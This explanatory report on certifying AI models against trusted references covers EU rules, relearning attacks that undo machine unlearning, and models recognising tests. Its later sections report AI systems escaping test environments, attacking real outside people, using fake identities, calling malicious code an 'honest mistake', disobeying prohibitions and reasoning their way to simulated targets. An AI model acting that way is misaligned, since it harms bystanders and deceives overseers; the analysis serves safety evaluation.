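
Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without the chapter's full assessment. In their statement, the drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. The companies had their own safety policies, but practice was uneven. Campos says that Google released Gemini 2.5 long before publishing its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, and that it was unclear whether the company had finished the evaluations by then.

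This exception resembles the 1976 decision to let manufacturers use existing medical devices as predicates, but it probably matters less. A new model can't score materially higher than its reference, so a developer can't use a model from early 2025 as the reference for a much more capable one from 2026. The exception mainly helps smaller or specialised models whose abilities are still at the 2025 level. A developer also can't use an old model as a reference if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the old model's risks are unacceptable.

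The chapter contains another exemption, which requires no evidence that the reference model is safe. Developers normally have to protect a model's weights from theft, but not if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is based on *marginal risk*, the additional danger a model creates when others are already available, because a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model. If the downloadable model is dangerous, the weaker one may be dangerous too.

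Some developers make a similar argument about their competitors. Clauses in their safety policies let them consider changing their approach if a rival deploys increasingly capable and potentially unsafe models. At a meeting of the code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This caution makes sense because if two companies each justify a less safe model by pointing to the other's, both can lower their standards without showing that their models are acceptably safe.

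### Can an exempted model become a reference?

If a developer could use each exempted model as the reference for the next, small increases in risk could add up, as they can with medical devices. The chapter seems to prevent this, though not explicitly.

A model can become a reference only if it has undergone the full assessment or was on the market before the chapter's publication. The six-month rule describes an exempted model as one for which the developer has skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. Read together, these provisions mean that an exempted model cannot be a reference until the developer completes those parts. Every comparison would then be with a model that somebody had assessed directly, or with one from before July 2025.

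A developer might argue that the full assessment is complete once it has done everything the chapter requires for that particular model. On this reading, an exempted model that doesn't need external evaluation can have a complete assessment without one. This is hard to reconcile with the six-month rule, under which the developer may later have to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts". The AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

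### From "safely derived" to "similarly safe"

The third draft of the code, from March 2025, contained an earlier version of the rule that used the term "safely derived models". *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might have applied that version. Under the template, a company that makes minor changes to a model it has already assessed may omit some or all of the assessment for the modified version if the reasons for accepting the original clearly still apply.

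In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicating work for derived models. The case for this is strong when the changes are minor. A company that trains a model a little further to write in a friendlier style would gain little by repeating every test for biological weapons risks. But a small amount of training can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a safe original is not enough to show that the new version is safe.

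METR's spring template had also excluded models "similar to other safe models" from external assessment. The final chapter has a single category that does not depend on a model's origin, so a model trained separately from the safe one can qualify if it meets the conditions. A modified version of a safe model can still fail if it scores materially higher. By August, METR (2025) had updated its template to match, with a section called "Similarly safe or safer models".

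The change makes the rule more useful for families of models, such as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, whose members may have different weights. But it weakens one reason for trusting the comparison, which is that a slightly modified model inherits most of its weights from the original. A model in the same family that was trained from scratch may differ from the original in ways nobody has looked for.

### Deciding when to test again

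The code also requires each signatory to choose trigger points for quick tests of a model that is still changing, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) links this approach to the principle of proportionality, since developers run more extensive evaluations when lighter ones show a need for them. Companies describe their procedures in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared with the code.

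METR's earlier template recommended an assessment at every twofold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training computation that also accounts for better algorithms. A model trained with 1.9 times the effective compute of the last one assessed would not trigger another assessment. Such a rule is more permissive than Appendix 2 because it allows some growth in capability before requiring another test.

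Whether a model reaches the trigger also depends on which version it is compared with. If a company measured each version against the one before, five successive 1.9-fold increases would multiply effective compute by about 25 without reaching the trigger. If the company measured from the last version it tested, the second increase would trigger an assessment. A company that follows the code also has to complete the chapter's assessment before it puts a new model on the market, whether or not the model has reached a trigger.

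### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for advanced models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It could therefore test a model itself if it doubted the developer's claim that the model was similar to a safe one.

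Outsiders will find it harder to learn how often developers use the exemption, because a developer that uses it doesn't have to publish the summary where readers would expect to see that disclosed. The AI Office receives the justification in the Model Report, so it could publish the number of exempted models without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

The first enforcement case concerns AI agents that attacked other organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked the companies for information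 on subjects including security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Appendix 2 mainly affects what a developer must do when it puts a model on the market, so a case about escapes during testing may not clarify the exemption. But the incidents are relevant to the choice of reference, because a model that has broken into other organisations' systems would be a poor safe reference for cyber-attacks or loss of control. A smaller sibling trained on similar data by similar methods may have the same tendency, even if it scores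 lower on a hacking benchmark.

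## Models trained to match one that never learned the dangerous material

A developer can train a language model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but the model keeps the knowledge, and a little further training can make it answer. *Machine unlearning* aims to remove the knowledge itself. The surest way is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted text, but this is very expensive for a large model. Researchers therefore look for cheaper ways to make the existing model behave as the retrained one would.

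The reference model, often called the *oracle*, is retrained without the dangerous material, and the altered model is the candidate. Success is often defined as equivalence to the reference. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) calls retraining the "gold standard" and describes an ideal method as one whose model behaves like the retrained one on arbitrary inputs.

### Which data the reference has to lack

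Much of the early work responded to privacy law. If a retailer's customer invokes the European right to be forgotten, the retailer may have to remove that person's records from its model, and the updated model should match one trained on everyone else's records. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this kind of removal *untraining* and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole subject or behaviour.

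Suppose the training data contains 10,000 papers on dangerous viruses and the developer finds only 100 of them. A model retrained without those 100 will learn much the same virology from the other 9,900, so a candidate that matches it perfectly is still dangerous. For safety, the reference has to be a model trained without any of the 10,000, even though the developer can't list them all.

The formal definition used in privacy research compares weights, not outputs. Training involves random choices, so retraining produces a distribution over possible weights. Let $U$ be the weights after untraining and $O$ the weights after retraining. For every set $R$ of possible weights, the definition requires

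$$\Pr[U\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[O\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same with $U$ and $O$ exchanged. This combines a multiplicative tolerance with an additive one. If somebody later applies the same further training to both models, the results still satisfy the inequality with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, because the new weights depend only on the old ones and the training procedure. Checking the definition for a large language model would take many retrained copies, so researchers usually compare outputs instead. They then lose the guarantee about further training.

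### The oracle-matching experiment

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measured how much that loss matters. They gave unlearning an unrealistic advantage by training the oracle first and using it as a teacher.

In the language setting, the original model had 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. The aim was to remove the original's Korean ability while keeping its English. The paper calls the original the "reference model", but here the reference is the oracle. In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million weights. The original learned all four operations from equations such as 36 / 9 = 4 and from short word problems, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction. Both were also trained on ordinary English text.

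Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on Korean and English text, and on all four operations in the arithmetic setting. Training brought the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero only when their probabilities are the same, close to zero. On text like that used in this training, the retrained model was about as bad at Korean as a model that had never been trained on it.

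The researchers then ran a *relearning attack*, training the candidate on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's training data. For arithmetic, they used about 2 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and recorded the attacker's best result at every stage. The candidate regained Korean, multiplication and division much faster than the oracle learned them.

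Lee and colleagues also trained a second student, with the same design but random starting weights, to match the same oracle on the same data. Its KL divergence from the oracle also fell close to zero, but under attack it learned the removed ability about as slowly as the oracle did. The important difference between the two students was that the first had started from weights that already encoded the ability.

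In an online discussion of the paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers mentions that even the oracle reached 50% in arithmetic under this attack. A model that matches the oracle's resistance is therefore slower to acquire an ability, but can still acquire it.

### Two tiny networks with identical outputs

The students' outputs were very close to the oracle's but not identical, so a sceptic might blame the difference. A small example shows that even identical outputs on every possible input would not be enough.

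Take a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Network A has $a=10$ and $b=0$, while network B has $a=0.1$ and $b=0$. Both output 0 whatever the input, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Now train each one to return 1 when given 1, by gradient descent on half the squared error, $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step changes $b$ by

$$-0.01\,(ab-1)\,a=0.01\,a$$

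and leaves $a$ alone, because the gradient for $a$ contains a factor of $b$, which is zero. In network A, $b$ becomes 0.1 and the output becomes $10\times0.1=1$, so the network has learned the task in one step. In network B, $b$ becomes 0.001 and the output is 0.0001. It needs about 300 steps to get halfway.

Network A resembles the original model after oracle matching. Its useful first stage is still intact but no longer affects the output. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers a similar explanation for real models. Fine-tuning quickly suppresses a behaviour but at first barely changes the internal representations, and later training can reuse them.

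Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, states the general point formally: two systems can agree on every chosen test of present behaviour and still respond differently to the same future training. A certifier therefore has to distinguish two claims:

- *Equivalence of present outputs*: the candidate and the reference give nearly the same distribution of outputs on each input.
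- *Equivalence after modification*: if anyone applies the same change to both, from a stated set of changes, the resulting models are also equivalent.

Lee and colleagues' candidate met the first standard on the text they used and failed the second. The harm-rate bound from the first section requires only that the models' present outputs be equivalent, but it covers only the model that the testers compared, not later modified versions of it.

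### When the difference matters

The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run a relearning attack, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which such attacks had recovery rates above 88% against leading unlearning methods. A company that keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model faces a similar problem, although it can screen their training data for obviously dangerous material.

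Screening may not be enough, because the same paper cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning. If the retailer downloads an unlearned model and trains it on refund policies, the retailer might restore the dangerous knowledge without meaning to. A developer that keeps training its own model runs the same risk, so it would need to test the new version.

If the weights stay fixed behind a monitored interface, users can prompt the model but can't train it. The relevant standard is then whether its current outputs match those of a model that never learned the dangerous material, and it doesn't matter how quickly it could relearn that material. In a later personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee accepts that suppressing a behaviour may be enough for some threats. But the outputs also have to match on the hostile prompts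 that users will try, and the company has to keep the weights from being stolen.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training also has limits as a safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained without text on dangerous biology could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. A certifier who relies on a model's ignorance should also check which documents the model can look up.

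A certifier can check equivalence after modification by fine-tuning the candidate and the oracle on the same dangerous material and comparing how fast they learn. This requires permission to fine-tune both, and the result covers only the attacks that the certifier tried. In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the protective method RepNoise resisted some attacks but was much weaker against one that slightly shrank and disturbed the weights before retraining, so a certifier who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have overrated it.

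### Damaging the model before repairing it

Starting from random weights kept the second student from inheriting the hidden ability, which suggests a remedy. In practice, developers have no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used existing unlearning methods to produce teachers. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on Korean text. Lee and colleagues then trained a new student with random weights to imitate each teacher, a process called *distillation*. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, in some cases nearly as well as the oracle.

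The teacher has to unlearn the dangerous material before distillation, because filtering the distillation text may not be enough. In the online discussion, one of the researchers imagines a teacher that knows a company has data centres in two towns, one of them secret. Even if the student is trained only on sentences about the public one, the teacher will assign a high probability to both towns' names when predicting the location, and the student will learn both.

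Training a fresh student costs roughly as much as retraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues proposed *UNDO* (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of from random weights. If $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the damaged copy has weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

$\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to remove, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. The developer then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of the performance worth keeping. A larger $\alpha$ makes the model more resistant to relearning but lengthens this training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

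A critic in the online discussion called these results "underwhelming". Closing half the gap in resistance between ordinary unlearning and the oracle took about 30% of the compute needed for retraining, and the critic had hoped for near-perfect resistance at 1%. The researchers replied that their attack was unusually strong and that nobody had previously been able to trade compute for resistance in this way. They were also surprised that full distillation had taken about as much compute as retraining, so a company with better distillation methods might need less.

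The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and tried to remove knowledge measured by WMDP, a set of questions on biology and hacking that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning, but some rival methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. With $\alpha=0.25$, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha=0.6$, the value that had worked well in the small settings, it fell to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The researchers blame insufficient repair, since they could use only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train the model. That explanation is plausible, but no one has yet shown that a longer repair works.

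Distillation may also pass on more than a developer intends. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found exceptions to Lee's claim that hidden traits pass from teacher to student only if both start from the same weights. The researchers gave small teacher models a preference for some animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained students on the lists. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than every comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, typically by 0.8 points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's full probabilities can also transfer a numerical skill, even after researchers filter out text related to the task. Neither experiment used a teacher that had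 unlearned the trait, but both are reasons to attack the finished student as well as the teacher.

### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the oracle-matching experiment on a larger model. The closest evidence comes from comparisons between larger models trained on filtered data, which are in effect oracles, and models given unlearning or other safeguards after training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights. Those that had never seen the filtered-out biology text resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

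In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, and the gap grew with model size. Filtering was also ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. These comparisons agree with Lee and colleagues' result but don't isolate its cause, because nobody first trained the unlearned models to match the filtered ones.

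In the essay, Lee goes further and suspects that no method of removing knowledge after training that uses little compute will withstand a determined attacker. *RepSelect* (2026) is evidence that such methods can still improve. In each of 15 tests, its method reduced the probability of unwanted answers, measured after a relearning attack, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival, with little loss of general knowledge. On one dataset, the reduction was only 13% per token, though this compounds to about 99.9% over a 50-token answer. But a method that beats its rivals can still produce a model that falls well short of matching one that never learned the material.

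Developers can also plan for removal before they start training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine chosen knowledge to designated weights during training, and reports that the removal withstands hostile fine-tuning. The method requires some extra compute, and developers have to decide in advance what to remove.

### When the order of training changes the result

Unlearning methods that need little compute may not even make a model's present outputs match those of one that never learned the material. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies *local* methods, which use only the data to be forgotten. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on that data.

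Consider a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $y$ from $x$ as $xw$. Each step of gradient ascent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, replaces $w$ with $w+2\eta x(xw-y)$. If two models start with different weights, subtracting one update from the other gives

$$w_1'-w_2'=(1+2\eta x^2)(w_1-w_2).$$

Two models that learned the same datasets in different orders usually end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent multiplies this gap by the same factor at every step. If the factor is 1.1, the gap is 117 times as large after 50 steps, so at most one of the two can stay close to the retrained model. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many weights.

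The researchers then tested five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Each was trained in four stages, on following instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics and refusing unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusal stage, then used three local methods to make the models unlearn the refusals. In two of the larger models, the effect on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on when the refusal stage came. Models usually unlearned the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last.

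The result doesn't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, or training designed to make later removal easier. It doesn't cover oracle matching either, because that used the data to be kept, the data to be removed and an oracle. But a company that downloads somebody else's model often has neither the original data nor a record of the training order. If the company relies on a local method, a successful test on one model is weak evidence about another, even if both learned from the same data.

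## Systems that recognise a test: diesel cars and language models

For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met emission limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road. Their software recognised the official test and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. Anyone who certifies a system on its test results assumes that it will behave the same way in use, but Volkswagen had designed these cars to behave differently.

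Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the excess. Both Volkswagens met the limit on laboratory rollers. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

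The laboratory test had fixed conditions so that results from different cars and laboratories would be comparable. Every car followed the same published sequence of speeds, within a narrow range of temperatures, with its driven wheels on rollers and its steering wheel still. Few real journeys meet these conditions, so the software could recognise the test from ordinary sensor readings. The cars would have kept passing however many times the test was repeated. In the harm-rate bound, the distance $\delta$ between test inputs and deployment inputs was close to 1, so the laboratory results put almost no limit on what the cars did elsewhere.

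After the scandal, the European Union introduced a road test that it had already begun to prepare. Since September 2017, new car models have had to meet an emissions limit on public roads while carrying portable instruments. Traffic and weather vary, and portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, so the rules set the road limit at a multiple of the laboratory limit, called the *conformity factor*. It was 2.1 at first and 1.5 for new models from January 2020. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, the road limit was therefore 168 milligrams and then 120. A car emitting 15 times its laboratory limit on the road would fail under either factor. The road test applies only within certain ranges of conditions such as temperature and altitude, but it covers much more of people's actual driving than the laboratory test does.

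Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, for instance because its training data include published test questions.

### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

A certifier cares whether a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test and still behave as before, even if it mentions the test. It may also change its behaviour without mentioning the test. Researchers measure recognition, mentions of the test and changes in behaviour in different ways.

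In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

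A detection score also puts a lower limit on $\delta$. Suppose a detector labels 60% of test inputs as tests, but only 10% of real inputs. "The detector says test" is then an event with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of input is at least 0.5. If the distance is $\delta$, no threshold can separate the two rates by more than $\delta$, which limits the detection score $A$ to

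$$A\le1-\tfrac12(1-\delta)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta\ge1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

A score of 0.83 implies that $\delta$ is at least 0.42. Needham and colleagues mixed many tests with many kinds of use, so the figure for any particular test could be different. But a certifier whose test was that easy to recognise would have to allow for a harm rate at least 42 percentage points higher in deployment than in testing, which makes the bound useless.

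Evaluators read the reasoning that models write before acting to see whether they mention being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 simulated hacking exercises whose real purpose was to test its *alignment*, whether it acts as people intend. Mythos 5 wrote that this might be the purpose in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. It may have noticed more often than it wrote, or the question may have prompted the suspicion. Reading the reasoning alone could therefore badly understate how often models recognise a test.

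Models can also mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. If the retailer's model did this at the same rate, it would treat about 7,600 real conversations a day as simulated. How a model behaves when it takes a conversation for a simulation can therefore affect real customers.

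Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an alignment audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

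cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in direction or in size. That seems a fair complaint. A choice that awareness influenced could be a refusal to do something dangerous or a minor decision about how to word a reply, and a certifier would treat a 43% rate very differently in the two cases.

When a model recognises a test, the direction of the error can depend on what it thinks the test is for. If it believes its targets are simulated, it may attack more readily than it would in real life, so the test overestimates the danger. The test can also underestimate the danger, because a model may hold back if it suspects someone is checking its conduct. Both happened in the AISI's work on Mythos 5.

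### An attack during a British test

In July 2026 the UK AISI was testing how well models could hack. It gave each one a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the testers left the models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

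On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network. They stopped the tests within about an hour and reviewed all 122 runs. In ten of them, a model had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

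In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it then concluded that the target system must obtain software from the code-sharing website GitHub. It chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, submitted a malicious change, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the change was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

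UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm and accepted part of the blame. Some of the instructions wrongly prohibited the model from using the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route anyway. But faulty instructions can't be the full explanation, because UK AISI found that in some runs the model went outside the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

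Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the testers had invented them. The AISI could not tell at first whether the model had honestly mistaken real people for part of the exercise. This matters for certification because better information could fix an honest mistake.

### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the information given to the model. During a long task, the record of earlier work becomes too long for the model to take in, so software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection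 was real. They then let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

The experiment used 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples with 16 clarifications, where "continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. By the usual calculation, this gives 95% confidence that the underlying rate is above about 89%.

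The same clarifications did change what the model said. With about four of them in the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With more, it gave that answer more often, but its attack rate did not change.

An explicit order worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", only three of 25 samples continued. So the model mostly obeyed a stated prohibition, but did not infer one from facts that would have led a person to do so. Three in 25 is still a high rate of disobedience to a direct order, although in ordinary use such an order would usually come from the developer or user, not from a summary.

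Other models showed the same mismatch between words and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

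This is a serious problem for any comparison based on questions and answers. If a certifier had asked Mythos 5 and a conscientious security expert whether it was acceptable to attack this maintainer, both would mostly have said no. As with the moral Turing test, their matching answers would not have shown whether they would carry out the attack.

The researchers also examined the models' arguments for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. In 90% of the relevant responses, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Every invalid argument supported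 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated rather than real.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because honest errors should sometimes point the other way. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process and say their evidence is indirect.

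Anthropic reached a similar view of an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library for Python software. The company had first described it as closer to an operational failure because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task.

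### Two readings of the newer models' results

To see how common this behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the models' reasoning to see why they made no attempt in other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
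|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, and they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Anthropic may have trained them better, in which case they would behave just as well in real use. Or they may have become better at recognising this kind of test and behaved well because they recognised it. Either explanation would produce the same low numbers in the table.

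Some arithmetic shows how much the second reading requires. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs, and attacks in a share $r$ of all runs. Even if every attack came in a run that it didn't recognise, its attack rate in those runs could be at most

$$\frac{r}{1-a}.$$

If Opus 5 recognised the test in 60% of runs, its rate in the other runs could be at most 2.5%, because its overall rate is 1%. That is far below Mythos 5's rate of 60%. If awareness of the test explained the whole difference, so that Opus 5 was just as dangerous as Mythos 5 when it didn't recognise a test, Opus 5 would have to recognise the test in more than 98% of runs.

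That is only slightly reassuring. A model could recognise tests without saying so, and far more often than its reasoning suggests, as Mythos 5's figures of 2% and 45% illustrate. The runs it fails to recognise as tests may also be the ones that gave it the least reason to attack. Better training could also account for part of the fall, and awareness of being tested for the rest.

Anthropic leans towards training as the explanation. XenoSpectrum reports that the company's October assessment suggested improved alignment training may have contributed, while the AISI said it couldn't rule out awareness of being tested. Anthropic had offered some experimental support in September, reporting that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. This is better evidence than a comparison between released models, which differ in many ways, but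 it concerns one behaviour that contributes to the attacks, not the attacks themselves.

In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in the behaviours under test about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% in the AISI's exercises. These newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30% could therefore be an overestimate, and the 1% could be an underestimate because the models suspected a test of alignment. The estimates are too far apart for either to be used as a harm rate for deployment.

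By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. These results are also difficult to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Järviniemi and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra's attacks still went beyond its instructions. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said this while attacking a real person.

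The two zeros in the table should also be interpreted differently. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. An indistinguishability test that measured only the attack rate would treat the two models as equivalent, but a later version of GPT-5.5 that could overcome the obstacles might start to attack.

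### A match before release

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic assessed its behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", a model already in use. This came close to arguing from a trusted reference, with Opus 4.8 as the reference and Mythos 5 as the candidate. In the AISI's exercises, the two models' attack rates were 8% and 60%.

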